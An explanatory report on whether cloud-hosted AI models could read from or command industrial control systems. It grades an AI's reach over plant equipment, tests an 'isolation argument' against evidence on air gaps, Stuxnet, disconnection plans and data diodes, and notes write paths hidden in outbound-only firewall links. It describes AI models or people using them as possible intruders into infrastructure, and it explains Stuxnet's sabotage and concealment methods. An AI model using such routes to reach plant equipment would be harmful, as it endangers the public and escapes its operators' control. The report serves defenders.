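# Network separation between industrial control systems and internet-hosted AI

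## Control equipment, its networks and what it means for a cloud model to reach it

Industrial control systems are the computers, instruments and networks that run physical processes. They open and close breakers in power grids, start pumps in waterworks and hold temperatures steady in chemical plants. Engineers long kept this equipment apart from office computers and the internet. The most capable AI models run in their providers' data centers, and people use them over the internet. Whether such a cloud model could change what a pump or a breaker does depends first on the networks between them.

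Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks on the plant side that monitor or control physical equipment. Information technology (IT) means those on the office side. These terms are fairly settled, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets them out in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023).

### One measurement and one command

Suppose a pumping station keeps a storage tank full. A sensor measures the depth of the water, say 4.1 meters, and sends the value to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer that runs the same short program repeatedly. The PLC compares the depth with the set point, a target value stored in its memory, which here is 4.5 meters. It then sends a signal to an actuator, here the switch that starts the pump motor. The water rises, the sensor sends a new value, and the cycle repeats. NIST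 calls this arrangement of sensor, controller and actuator a control loop and gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. The loop runs without a person or any network connection outside the station.

The 4.1-meter reading also goes to a control center. A remote terminal unit (RTU) collects readings at an outlying site and exchanges data with the center by radio, telephone line, cable or satellite. At some sites a PLC also does this job. A server at the control center polls each site at a fixed interval, such as 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's examples. The server, its software and the communications equipment form a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. Water utilities, pipelines, railways and power grids use SCADA because their equipment is spread over a wide area. A refinery or power station, where everything is on one site, more often uses a distributed control system,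 which divides the work between a supervisor and local controllers in much the same way.

The server sends the reading to an operator screen, called a human-machine interface, and to a historian, a database that logs readings over time. Office planners want those figures for reports and budgets, so many companies link the office network to the control center. In the large SCADA system that NIST uses as an example, the office network has access to every control center. The office network also connects to the internet.

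Suppose an operator expects a hot weekend and wants more water in reserve, so she types 5.0 on her screen. The server sends the new set point to the station, where the PLC stores it in place of the old one. On its next cycle, the PLC starts the pump because the water level is below the set point. SCADA systems can also send direct commands, such as an instruction to open a particular breaker. An engineer with the right access can even change the controller's program. Many PLCs have a physical key switch to guard against program changes, and NIST advises owners to leave the key in the "Run" position except while someone is programming the device.

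Some equipment acts without instructions from the control center. A protective relay watches the current on a power line and trips a breaker when it detects a fault. A safety instrumented system, common in refineries and chemical plants, has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a fixed threshold. Designers traditionally kept safety systems air-gapped, with no network connection to other systems, though some newer products exchange data with the ordinary controls.

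### Levels, and the difference between a plant and an office

Engineers usually classify this equipment using the Purdue model, a hierarchy of levels. The table follows the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with other US agencies and agencies from six other countries.

| Level | What belongs there | In the water example |
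|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors and actuators | Level sensor, pump switch |
| 1: Local controllers | PLCs and RTUs | The station's PLC |
| 2: Local supervisory | SCADA, distributed control systems, operator screens | Control server and the operator's screen |
| 3: Site-wide supervisory | Historians, production management systems | The log of tank levels |
| 4 and 5: Enterprise and business networks | Office IT | Planning, billing, email |

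The internet lies beyond level 5. Careful operators put a buffer network, or DMZ, between levels 3 and 4.

The model sorts equipment by function, but real wiring does not always follow it. NIST notes that field sites often have their own modem or network link so that technicians can diagnose faults remotely. Such a link can bypass the upper levels entirely. An unsecured radio link inside a plant may also form part of the network's edge without appearing on any network diagram, according to *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, a January 2026 document from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners in six other countries.

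Control systems also need less throughput than office systems but tolerate less delay, and even variation in delay can be unacceptable. A plant may have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead, whereas an office worker can just reboot a frozen computer. NIST puts the typical lifetime of IT components at three to five years and that of OT components at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer. Many older control devices therefore lack encryption and password protection, and their processors may not have the capacity to add them. A device without a password will act on a well-formed message from any machine that can reach it, so the surrounding network is its main protection.

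### Five grades of reach

"Reach" can mean anything from reading a tank level to stopping a pump, so it helps to grade it.

- None. No data from the plant gets to the model, and nothing from the model gets to the plant.
- Receiving data. The model gets readings, for instance an hourly export from the historian, and has no way to act on the station.
- Advising a person who acts. The model recommends a tank level of 5.0 meters, and an operator types it in or decides against it.
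- Changing settings within limits enforced on site. The model's output goes straight to the controller, which accepts any value between, say, 3.5 and 5.2 meters and discards the rest.
- Commanding equipment directly. The model can stop the pump, open a breaker or replace the controller's program.

To receive data from a plant, a cloud model needs only a read path, which is a route that carries data from the plant to an outside system. To give advice, it also needs a person to advise. To change settings or command equipment, it needs a write path, which is a route that lets an outside system do either.

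A case counts as direct command rather than bounded settings if the range check runs in the same cloud software as the model, or if the model can edit the range, because nothing on site then limits the model. The boundary of the advice category is also unclear, since an operator who approves every suggestion without reading it provides no real check.

Each grade of reach can be authorized or unauthorized. It is authorized when the plant's owner, or a vendor acting for the owner, sets up the connection and allows it to be used that way. It is unauthorized when someone breaks in. The intruder might be an AI model acting as an agent, or a person who has a model write the attack code and then runs it from an ordinary computer. In the second case, the model's code reaches the plant, but the model itself never connects to it.

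An intruder can also misuse an authorized connection. A company may set up a link so that a model can read data, but if the link physically carries traffic both ways, an intruder who takes it over may be able to do more than read. How far the intruder could get depends on the wiring and the defenses, not on the grade of reach the owner authorized.

All of this concerns models in distant data centers. An on-site model runs on hardware inside the operator's own network, so it needs no outside connection.

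### Which control loops could a distant model serve?

Some control loops run too fast for a cloud model to control, even over a flawless two-way connection. The power grid has the widest spread of speeds. In *Electricity Transmission System Research and Development*, a paper for the US Department of Energy, Dagle and Schoenwald (2021) describe grid controls as clustered at two extremes: fast controls that act locally on local measurements, and slow, supervisory controls that span a wide area and usually involve people.

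Protective relays are among the fastest control equipment, because a short circuit will destroy equipment if it lasts. Most modern relays identify one in about 5 milliseconds, and some of the newest take 2. The breaker then takes a few cycles of the 60-hertz current to clear the fault. *Electric Grid Control Algorithms Open Problems* (2009) allows 100 milliseconds for fault protection, presumably because it includes the breaker's time. Governors, which adjust a generator's output as the grid's frequency drifts, also work locally and continuously.

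Automatic generation control is slower. North America has about 100 balancing areas, each responsible for matching its own generation to demand. Software in each area's control center measures power flows to and from neighboring areas and the error in the grid's frequency, combines them into one figure called the area control error, and adjusts selected generators to reduce it. The measurements typically refresh every four seconds, according to Dagle and Schoenwald. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the continent's mandatory grid standards, sets the outer limit at six seconds in *Balancing Authority Control*, and requires the system that calculates the figure to be available 99.5 percent of the year.

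Economic dispatch, the choice of how much each power plant should produce to keep costs lowest, runs on a timescale of minutes. PJM, which operates the largest US regional grid, sends output instructions to plants every five minutes through market operations centers. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, uses the same interval (*Real Time Market Operations*, 2025), and PJM's *SCED Overview* mentions markets that recalculate only every 15 minutes.

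The research group Epoch AI timed how quickly several cloud-hosted models began to reply with their reasoning switched off and an instruction to answer in a single word. With about 50,000 tokens of input (a token is a word or a piece of one), OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol took 1.32 seconds and GPT-6.1 Sol took 2.34. With about 850,000 tokens, the wait was 15 to 17 seconds. These figures include network and queueing time. Shorter prompts would reduce the wait somewhat, but Epoch's fitted curve for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, extrapolated to an empty prompt, still gives a wait of about half a second.

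Reasoning adds far more delay than distance does. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Sonnet 5*, Claude Sonnet 5 without reasoning starts to answer after 1.12 seconds and takes about 9 seconds to complete an answer of about 500 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra starts to answer after 3 seconds at its lowest reasoning setting, 73 seconds at the "high" setting and 352 seconds at the maximum.

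| Control task | Time available | Cloud-hosted model with a perfect connection |
|---|---|---|
| Protective relay | 2 to 5 milliseconds | Too slow by a factor of a hundred or more |
| Generator governor | Continuous | Too slow |
| Automatic generation control | About 4 seconds | Only with very short answers and little or no reasoning |
| Set points at SCADA polling speed | 5 to 60 seconds | Yes, with light reasoning at most |
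| Economic dispatch | 5 minutes, in some markets 15 | Yes, though the longest reasoning overruns 5 minutes |
| Tank levels, schedules, maintenance | Hours to days | Yes |

A smaller, specialized model would answer sooner than these general ones, but distance alone would make it too slow for the relay's job. Light in glass fiber covers roughly 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the round trip to a data center 500 kilometers away takes about 5 milliseconds, before any computation. Automatic generation control is the borderline case. A one-number reply takes less than four seconds on average, but a control loop needs the answer on time in every cycle, and Epoch found considerable variation in response times, which it attributes largely to queueing and routing. Using a model for this would have little benefit anyway, since ordinary software already does the arithmetic.

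Speed limits which control loops in the table a model can close, but a model can also affect equipment whose loops it is too slow to close. Engineers can update the settings of a digital relay remotely. A model with write access to those settings could spend ten minutes on a change that then determines how the relay responds within 5 milliseconds. A slow model could also send the command to open a breaker, because that takes only one command.

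The transmission lines between the Pacific Northwest and California can carry more power than would otherwise be safe because a remedial action scheme protects them. Operators "arm" the scheme in advance by choosing a response to each failure they have studied. If a line then trips, the scheme cuts hydroelectric generation in the north and switches off water pumps on the California aqueduct in the south. It can also connect a 1,400-megawatt braking resistor, typically for half a second. A cloud model could not intervene during that half second, but it would have plenty of time to do so earlier, when operators decide what to arm.

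Dagle and Schoenwald write that if the communications behind frequency control failed completely, power plants would stay at their last assigned set points while their governors kept the system stable. The risks would grow only if the outage continued.

### The isolation argument

People often claim, in looser terms, that AI models in data centers cannot reach control equipment at all. Stated in full, this isolation argument has four premises.

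1. Control equipment has no network path to the internet.
2. Where a path exists, it carries data out and nothing in.
3. Where a path runs both ways, rules or people keep AI from sending commands over it.
4. Neither an AI nor a person using one can break in.

The first three premises sort control equipment by its connection: none, outward only, or two-way. If they hold everywhere, no cloud-hosted model is authorized to change a setting or command a machine. The second premise still allows a model to receive data, and none of the premises rules out an operator taking a model's advice. The fourth premise deals with intrusion.

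Each premise also covers cases where the one before it fails, so a defender can concede that some plants have internet connections and keep the conclusion. But the premises are universal statements, and a more cautious defender would write "nearly all" into each, then have to show that the exceptions are too few or too minor to matter.

This four-part version is a reconstruction; people in the industry tend to assert one or two parts at a time. A half-joking commentary on the power-industry site Energy Central comes close to the first premise, stating that the control systems of transmission substations are "virtually never connected to the internet". It adds that substations always connect to a control center, and that almost all control centers connect to the internet. Selena Larson, then an analyst at the industrial security firm Dragos, combined isolation with the difficulty of intrusion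 at the 2019 RSA security conference. *Hackers Can't Cause Crippling Blackouts, Expert Says*, in Tom's Guide, reports her argument that hackers could not easily black out North America because power plants use different makes of equipment and are often at least partly isolated from the internet and from one another, so an attack tailored to one site would not scale to many. Her argument is much weaker than the fourth premise, because it allows that a determined attacker could damage a single site.

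On the third premise, another Energy Central commentary argues that utilities cannot use AI whenever and wherever they want, and raises the question of what new risks follow when they use it with systems that monitor or control the grid.

In the debate about AI risk, the argument closest to the fourth premise concerns scale. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examines an AI-enabled attack that causes $100 billion in damage. GovAI estimates that this would require a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week, four orders of magnitude more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. It finds no single narrow technical bottleneck that would stop such an attack, and concludes that the main constraint is the attackers' operational capacity. These findings concern the difficulty of causing a national catastrophe and leave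 open whether an intruder with a model's help could get into one pumping station.

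## Air gaps, permanent and on demand

The first premise of the isolation argument is that control equipment has no network path to the internet. An air gap, the absence of any wired or wireless connection between a control network and other networks, would make this true. Where a real gap exists, a cloud-hosted model cannot read or change a tank level over a network, however capable it is. The premise therefore depends on how many sites have an air gap and whether they have it all the time.

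### What counts as a gap

Robert Shirey's *Internet Security Glossary* (2007) defines an air gap as a separation in which two systems have no physical connection and data passes between them only by hand, under human control. The second condition excludes networks linked by radio, which exchange data without a cable or anyone carrying it.

People often use the term for arrangements that fail this test. A firewall, for example, is a device that inspects traffic between two networks and blocks whatever its rules forbid. The path still exists, and a wrong rule or a flaw in the firewall's own software can open it. The SANS Institute, a US company that sells security training, surveys industrial security staff every year. Exploited firewalls or other devices at the network's edge figured in 24 percent of the incidents that respondents reported in 2026, according to Hinton (2026), in *Could The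 Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*

A private line that a utility leases from a telephone company carries no public internet traffic, but it still connects two networks and runs through equipment that the telephone company manages. In *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance*, WaterISAC, the US water sector's information-sharing center, highlights the advice to treat any carrier link as hostile.

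Staff may wrongly believe a network is isolated because the site drawings show no outside connection. Drawings record what the designers intended, and a supplier may have shipped a cabinet with a modem inside it. Britain's NCSC warns that hidden or undocumented devices in a product can change how a site connects, so someone has to inspect the equipment on site to check that the network is isolated.

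### Laptops, memory sticks, modems and radios

Suppose a technician downloads an update to her laptop at the office on Monday. On Tuesday she turns off the laptop's Wi-Fi and plugs it into a pumping station's controller for twenty minutes. The air gap holds on Tuesday, although anything harmful that the laptop picked up on Monday comes in with it. If the laptop is also using her phone's internet connection while it is plugged in, it is on both networks at once, and malware on it could relay commands from outside. The station then has no air gap until she unplugs the laptop.

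A USB drive can infect equipment behind an air gap without creating a network connection. In late 2012 the US government's industrial response team, ICS-CERT, reported that an outside technician had used a USB drive to install software updates at a power plant during a scheduled outage. The drive carried a virus, apparently not aimed at the plant, that infected about ten computers in the turbine control system and delayed the restart by roughly three weeks.

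A station with a forgotten cellular modem has had no air gap since someone installed the modem, because the modem connects it to a network. Whether a stranger can reach the modem depends on how the carrier set up the line, but internet scans regularly find control equipment exposed this way.

Radio links also break the gap, though they are less useful to a distant attacker. In 2000 Vitek Boden, who had worked for the contractor that installed radio-controlled sewage equipment in Maroochy Shire, Australia, used a computer and a two-way radio to send commands to the pumping stations. About 800,000 liters of raw sewage ran into parks and waterways. Boden needed no internet connection but had to be within radio range. A model in a data center would need an internet-connected transmitter near the site that someone had either put there or left open to misuse.

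### Stuxnet

The best-known case of code crossing an air gap is Stuxnet, a worm that security researchers discovered in 2010. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. Nicolas Falliere, Liam O Murchu and Eric Chien analyzed the code for the security company Symantec in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011).

Stuxnet spread on USB drives through a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files, which let its code run when a user opened the drive's folder. It also copied itself into project files for Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers use to program controllers. On a computer with Step 7 installed, it replaced the component that passes messages between the software and the controller. This let it add its own instructions to the controller and hide them from an engineer who looked at the program.

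It did this only when the equipment matched a stored description. One attack routine required a particular model of Siemens controller connected to at least 33 frequency converters, the devices that set the speed of a motor. The converters had to come from one of two makers, one Finnish and one Iranian, and run between 807 and 1,210 hertz. After finding a match, the code monitored the equipment for about two weeks. It then drove the motors up to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes, let them run normally for about 27 days, slowed them to 2 hertz for 50 minutes, and began again. A second routine, which the German control-system specialist Ralph Langner analyzed in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), closed valves to build up pressure in the centrifuges while replaying 21 seconds of recorded normal readings to the operators.

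The Symantec researchers concluded that the attackers would have needed the plant's design documents in advance, and probably a replica of the equipment to test the code on. The attack also needed someone to take the worm inside. Symantec traced the infections it had on record to five organizations with a presence in Iran, and the usual inference is that staff or contractors then unknowingly carried the worm in. Journalists have since reported that Dutch intelligence recruited someone with access to Natanz. No public account settles how each version got in.

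Stuxnet's makers expected the target computers to have no outside connection, so they built the whole sabotage routine into the code and did not need live control. Stuxnet did try to contact two servers on the internet when it landed on a connected machine, and copies on the same local network could pass updates to one another. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around the start of 2010, and considered Stuxnet a plausible cause.

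Stuxnet, often cited as proof that air gaps do not work, shows that a well-resourced attacker can cross one by getting malicious code carried inside. It is also evidence that air gaps hinder cloud-hosted models, because carried media provide no continuous link. An outside model could help write such code, given enough information about the plant. Once the USB stick was inside, however, the model could not receive readings, correct a mistake or try a second approach until someone carried data out and new code back in. A capable model is dangerous as an intruder mostly because it can look at a result and adapt, and the gap prevents it from doing so without a person carrying data across. An on-site model would not be limited in this way.

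People can also carry data across an air gap with authorization. An engineer might copy a month of pump logs to a USB stick, upload them to a cloud model from her office and return with a better pump schedule. The model has then received plant data and given advice, even though the plant's air gap is perfect. If she brings back a settings file and loads it without reading it, the model has in effect changed a setting, with a delay of an hour or a day.

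Researchers have also got data out of isolated computers through sound, heat, light and stray radio emissions, but these methods generally need malicious software already on the machine and a receiver close by.

### Are air gaps a myth?

Eric Byres, a Canadian control engineer, made the best-known case against relying on air gaps in *The Air Gap: SCADA's Enduring Security Myth* (2013). Byres argues that modern control systems need a steady supply of outside information, such as software patches, new production recipes and updated virus definitions. If the owner cuts the network cable, this information comes in on laptops and USB sticks instead, which are harder to supervise and just as easy to infect. Byres would rather have owners admit that the connections exist and defend them. He had developed an industrial firewall, so he had a commercial interest in that conclusion.

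The critics' most quoted evidence is the May 2011 testimony of Sean McGurk, who then ran the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity operations center. He told a House subcommittee that in hundreds of vulnerability assessments at private companies, assessors had never found the control network separated from the company's office network. They found an average of 11 direct connections between the two, and as many as 250 in extreme cases.

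Defenders of air gaps can accept nearly all of this. A network with 11 connections to the office has no air gap, so its troubles show that the owner was mistaken about the wiring, not that real gaps fail. Where a real gap exists, an attacker needs a person or device to carry in each attack, and the owner can search bags, scan USB sticks and lock the ports. In July 2026, four governments sided with the defenders in joint guidance on isolating vital systems, which rates physical isolation as "the most effective form of protection", as quoted in Waterfall Security's *Advice for isolating vital systems*. Waterfall sells hardware for one-way links, so there are commercial interests on both sides of the dispute.

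Calling the air gap a "myth" conflates the claim that few sites have one with the claim that gaps do little good. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger. Byres is right that USB sticks can carry malware across a gap, but an infected stick is far less useful to an attacker than an open connection, as the elaborate preparation behind Stuxnet shows.

How many sites are isolated is harder to say, because nobody has published a census. McGurk's figures are 15 years old and cover companies that took part in a government assessment, which may differ from those that did not. Newer data do not measure isolation directly. *Network Segmentation Failures Expand the Corporate Attack Surface* (Muncaster, 2026) reports an analysis by Forescout, a security vendor, of 47,700 network segments, the separate zones into which organizations divide their networks. Only 13 percent of the segments that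 contained OT devices contained nothing else. This figure does not directly measure outside connections, since a segment that mixes controllers with office workstations could be cut off from everything else, and one with only controllers could have a route to the internet. Still, a site that has let cameras and office computers share segments with its controllers is unlikely to have kept the whole site strictly isolated.

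Another security company, Claroty, found game consoles, Roku streaming sticks and Teslas on hospital and industrial networks, according to *Game consoles and Teslas are slipping past OT network segmentation* (Pogorelec, 2026). Somebody connected each device, probably without thinking of it as a security decision. Streaming sticks are of little use without the internet, and a Tesla has its own cellular connection. Owners' accounts are not much help in estimating the number of gaps either. In its 2023 survey, SANS reported that facilities' strong belief that their networks were segmented did not match what they had verified.

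### Where rules still call for a gap

Nuclear power is the clearest exception. Since 2009, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has required plants to protect their digital safety, security and emergency systems from cyberattack. Its *Regulatory Guide 5.71* describes an acceptable design with concentric levels of protection, in which data from the two innermost levels may only flow outward. A plant can meet this condition with a complete air gap or with a data diode, hardware that physically lets data pass in only one direction. A diode is not an air gap, but it also blocks commands from outside.

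An accident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows what such rules are meant to prevent. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, which was spreading randomly across the internet, infected a contractor's network. From there it traveled over a private line into the plant's office network, bypassing the firewall that staff had trusted, and then into the plant's own network. It knocked out a display of safety readings for almost five hours. The reactor was already shut down, and the operators had analog backups.

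Regulators can insist on a permanent air gap at nuclear plants partly because there are few of them and each has a large permanent staff. A water utility with 60 unattended pumping stations, or a wind farm whose manufacturer monitors it from another country, would lose much more by giving up its connections. Governments now recommend that most operators keep their connections but be ready to cut them.

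### Cutting the connections when trouble comes

NCSC and its partner agencies set out three strategies in January 2026. The bluntest is site isolation, in which the operator removes every external connection by unplugging cables or changing the rules on a network device. It suits sites with a flat network, where any device can reach any other, because these sites cannot isolate only part of the network. If the operator changes the rules, the device that enforces them has to be secure and up to date.

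A site with better internal controls can isolate a single service. If a pump manufacturer with remote access is breached, the utility can revoke that company's access and leave its other suppliers connected. The remaining strategy combines full isolation with hardware-enforced links. The operator cuts every connection except the data diodes, so readings still reach the people who need them but nothing can come back in. The NCSC considers this useful where losing the readings could be unsafe or have effects on a national scale.

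Of these measures, only disconnecting every cable and switching off every radio reliably produces an air gap. Changing a firewall rule blocks the path in software but leaves the physical connection in place. Revoking one supplier's access is sensible after a known break-in at that supplier, but it leaves the other suppliers' paths open and would do little against an intruder nobody had noticed yet.

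Australia has set the most demanding target. In October 2025, *CI Fortify* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2025) encouraged critical infrastructure operators to be able to maintain critical services for three months with vital OT, and the systems it depends on, isolated. CISA adopted the name for a US initiative in 2026, telling operators to assume that in a conflict their telecommunications, internet and vendor connections would be unreliable and that attackers would already have some access to the OT network. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA wanted operators to be able to work in isolation "for weeks to months".

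The two countries published the joint guidance with Britain and Canada on July 28, 2026, and CISA (2026) presented it as a plan for crises. iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* reports that the three-month target remained. The Australian Signals Directorate's announcement of the guidance, *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems*, named advanced AI among the technologies making attackers more capable.

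Most of the preparation is finding out what depends on what. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), operators should first identify the minimum set of systems that can deliver the critical service, then the customers who most need it, such as military sites. They should then rank their networks by criticality and trust, map the connections to the vital systems, choose where to cut them, build the means to do so, and write and test a plan.

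Plans to disconnect on demand can fail when the control network has a hidden dependence on the office network. WaterISAC lists directory services, time synchronization and backups among the things to check. Suppose a water utility's operators log in to the control server with the same accounts they use for email, and a computer on the office network checks the passwords. When the utility cuts the link, the pumps keep running, but the next shift may be unable to log in. To prevent this, the utility would have to give the control network its own directory beforehand, which takes months at a site that cannot easily take the server offline.

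The May 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the US East Coast, showed how much a business can depend on its office systems. The attack hit the company's office computers, and the company shut down the pipeline as a precaution. The pipeline stayed shut for about five days, although investigators found no sign that the attackers had reached the control systems.

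The CI Fortify guidance is not binding on US operators. In *CISA's "CI Fortify" Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, the law firm Crowell & Moring expects it to matter anyway, because operators will find it hard to explain after an incident why they ignored a federal baseline.

### Running by hand

In November 2026 the OT Cyber Coalition, a Washington industry group, argued in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* that keeping infrastructure running through an attack should be a central aim of US policy on AI security. The report draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. It cites a SANS survey in which only 15 percent of respondents said their organizations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered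 attacks threaten critical infrastructure*).

The figure comes from the *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey*, which SANS (2026) presented on November 10. SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode, without centralized SCADA or distributed control, for more than 48 hours. In *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, Zorz (2026) reports that 15 percent said they were fully capable, 34 percent said partially, and 40 percent did not know. The remaining 11 percent or so presumably said no.

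Manual mode means running without the central control system, so this figure is not the share of plants that could survive being disconnected. A refinery that unplugs its outside links still has its control room, servers and controllers on site, and may be able to run on them for a long time. Disconnection and the loss of central control are most alike at utilities with scattered sites. If a water company stops trusting the carrier that links its pumping stations to the control center and disconnects from it, the company loses central control. Each station's PLC will keep filling its tank to the last set point, but any change means sending someone to the station.

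Manual operation also becomes necessary if attackers are already inside the control network, as CISA tells operators to assume. Cutting the outside links ends the attackers' live control but leaves behind any code they have planted, which can run without outside commands, as Stuxnet did. An operator who no longer trusts the control servers may have to run the plant without them while engineers rebuild them.

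Senior executives are more hopeful than the practitioners. SANS asked the executives separately how operations would fare if the company's office IT were completely compromised. Of those who answered, 38 percent expected to run indefinitely on isolated control systems, 62 percent expected to manage for a time on manual controls, and none expected a halt. The comparison is loose, since the two groups answered different questions, and Hinton notes that SANS did not disclose how many executives took part. The better reason to doubt the executives' optimism is that they test so little. Only 14 percent reported routine technical testing, and just 58 percent of the drills require plant managers and frontline operators, who would have to do the work, to take part.

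All the survey's figures are respondents' estimates about their own organizations, and seven security vendors sponsored it. The 40 percent who did not know may be the most informative result, because a site that had tried running by hand for two days would know. Only 29 percent test their resilience plans at least once a year. In the 2023 survey, a more encouraging 56 percent of organizations had a documented and exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity during an incident. The two results can both be right, because such a plan need not cover 48 hours or every critical process.

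Experience suggests that manual operation can work where staff still know how to do it. In December 2015 intruders opened breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within hours. Two months later, according to ICS-CERT, the companies were still operating under constraints. A utility that has replaced its local crews with remote control would find this harder. Even where crews remain, a response can depend on a few people. 68 percent of the SANS respondents said that losing one or two key employees would delay their response or put it at severe risk.

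John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, criticizes the coalition's recommendations as great advice that operators needed 15 or 20 years ago. He says some old systems cannot be isolated from the rest of the network without serious operational problems. This is a fair criticism of any plan that assumes disconnection is simple. It also counts against the first premise, because the systems he describes are connected.

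### Premise 1

The first premise is false as a universal statement. McGurk's assessments are enough to refute it, because a link to the office network is also a path to the internet, even through firewalls. There is no good evidence for the weaker claim of "nearly all" either, and a government program to teach operators how to disconnect would be pointless if they were already disconnected. Some equipment, including the safety systems of US nuclear plants, does sit behind a real air gap or a hardware equivalent, so a cloud-hosted model has no live route for sending it commands.

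Isolation on demand could separate other control systems from internet-hosted AI for a few days or, if the Australian target is ever met, for three months. But someone has to decide to disconnect in time. SANS respondents detected 41 percent of their incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in each of the two previous years. In the other cases, an intruder had at least a day on a connected network, which is a long time at the speed AI models work. During normal operation, when the systems are connected, the argument that they are isolated depends on what the connections allow through.

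## One-way links: data diodes and unidirectional gateways

The second premise of the isolation argument is that any path between control equipment and the internet carries data out but not in. A data diode makes this true of a single link by omitting the hardware that a return signal would need. A cloud-hosted model can receive plant readings over that link but cannot send anything back through it. However, many connections that owners call one-way do let traffic back in.

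### A link with half its parts missing

An ordinary fiber-optic link has two strands of glass, one carrying light from the plant to the office and the other carrying it back. Each end has a transmitter, which turns electrical signals into flashes of light, and a receiver, which turns the flashes back into electrical signals. A data diode keeps only the plant's transmitter, the office's receiver and the strand between them. The office end has no transmitter, so even an intruder who controls every computer in the office cannot send a signal to the plant over this link.

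*Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) describes a diode built from about $70 worth of parts. Story and den Besten used two media converters, small boxes that connect copper network cable to fiber, and covered the receiving box's transmit port with electrical tape. Network ports normally negotiate before they exchange data, so the sending box would not transmit unless light came back to it. They added an optical splitter, which satisfies the negotiation by returning some of the sender's own light to its receive port.

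One-way links can be analog as well as optical. EPRI, the US electric power industry's research institute, lists analog interfaces among the ways to pass data from operating equipment to monitoring systems. An example is a wire whose current rises with the water level.

The direction of a diode determines what it protects. Under Kenneth Biba's 1977 formal model, less trustworthy systems cannot corrupt a system that receives nothing from them. Control equipment needs this protection, so its diodes point outward, letting data leave but not enter. Military networks more often need secrecy, so their diodes point inward to keep data from leaving a classified network. NATO's *Arbit Data Diode 10GbE* catalogue entry describes one that moves data from an open network to a closed one, using "pitcher" and "catcher" servers. On a control network, an inward diode would keep the plant's readings secret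 but let outside commands reach its pumps.

### Getting ordinary software across

Most network software depends on replies. To send readings to an office database over TCP, which most internet services use, a plant's historian must first request a connection and wait for the office computer to accept. It then resends any data that the office computer doesn't acknowledge. Across a diode, the acceptance never arrives, so the historian never sends its first reading. It can't even find the receiver, because a computer normally queries the local network for the device with a given address and waits for an answer. Story and den Besten had to enter the receiver's address by hand.

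Data diodes carry traffic in only one direction, so they use simpler protocols such as UDP, which sends packets without waiting for a reply. The receiver cannot request a lost packet again. In Story and den Besten's tests, 99.99 percent of the losses occurred because the receiving program was too slow to process incoming packets. The basic transfer tool netcat completed only 93.89 percent of its transfers. With suitable settings, three other programs completed all of theirs, either by sending the data more than once or by adding redundant data from which the receiver could rebuild missing packets. A checksum lets the receiver detect a damaged file, but the receiver cannot report the damage to the sender, so someone on the receiving side has to watch for gaps.

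Engineers put a proxy, an intermediary computer, on each side of the diode so that the historian and the database don't have to handle these complications. The plant-side proxy accepts the historian's connection, acknowledges its packets and sends the readings across. The office-side proxy opens a new connection to the database and delivers them. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) describes this arrangement for a power utility and notes that the receiving side's replies never go back over the one-way link. Some engineers call the whole assembly a unidirectional gateway and reserve "data diode" for the bare link, as *Tactical Data Diodes for Industrial Automation and Control Systems* does, but many use the terms interchangeably.

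Plants commonly use a gateway to maintain a second historian. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of lecture notes, describes a setup in which the sending computer reads from the plant's historian and the receiving computer writes the same values to a replica in the office network or the DMZ. Office software queries only the replica, so an analyst or a cloud-hosted model can run as many queries as needed, and even crash the replica, without affecting the original. NCSC recommends this kind of one-way copy.

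### Firewalls that allow only outbound connections

NCSC also advises that every connection start from inside the OT network, so that the owner does not have to leave a port open to inbound connections. A firewall can enforce this. "Outbound" refers only to which side opens the connection. Once it is open, data can flow in both directions, even though people may describe the link as one-way.

When a data logger at a pumping station uploads an hour of readings to a cloud service, the firewall records that the station opened the connection. When the service confirms receipt, the firewall lets the reply in because it belongs to that connection. This is called stateful filtering, and it is also why people can browse the web from behind a firewall.

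If the logger's software requests new settings at each upload, the cloud service can include a pump speed in its reply, and the firewall will normally let the reply through. A model that runs that service therefore has a write path into the station, even though nobody outside ever opened a connection to it.

NCSC suggests that the simplest one-way arrangement might combine a protocol such as UDP with network rules that block incoming traffic. This has the same effect as a diode as long as the rules are correct and the firewall enforces them. Story and den Besten point out that an attacker who exploits a flaw in the firewall could change its rules, and that AI is speeding up the discovery of such flaws. A diode has no rules that an attacker could change or an operator could misconfigure to open a return path.

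### Cross-domain solutions

A diode controls which way data moves but does not check its content. Armed forces and intelligence agencies often need to exchange data between networks they trust to different degrees. For this they use cross-domain solutions, which combine several controls to check the data itself. A cross-domain solution might, for instance, accept only messages in a fixed format. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) lists diodes among the common components of these systems, alongside content filters and specialized appliances called guards.

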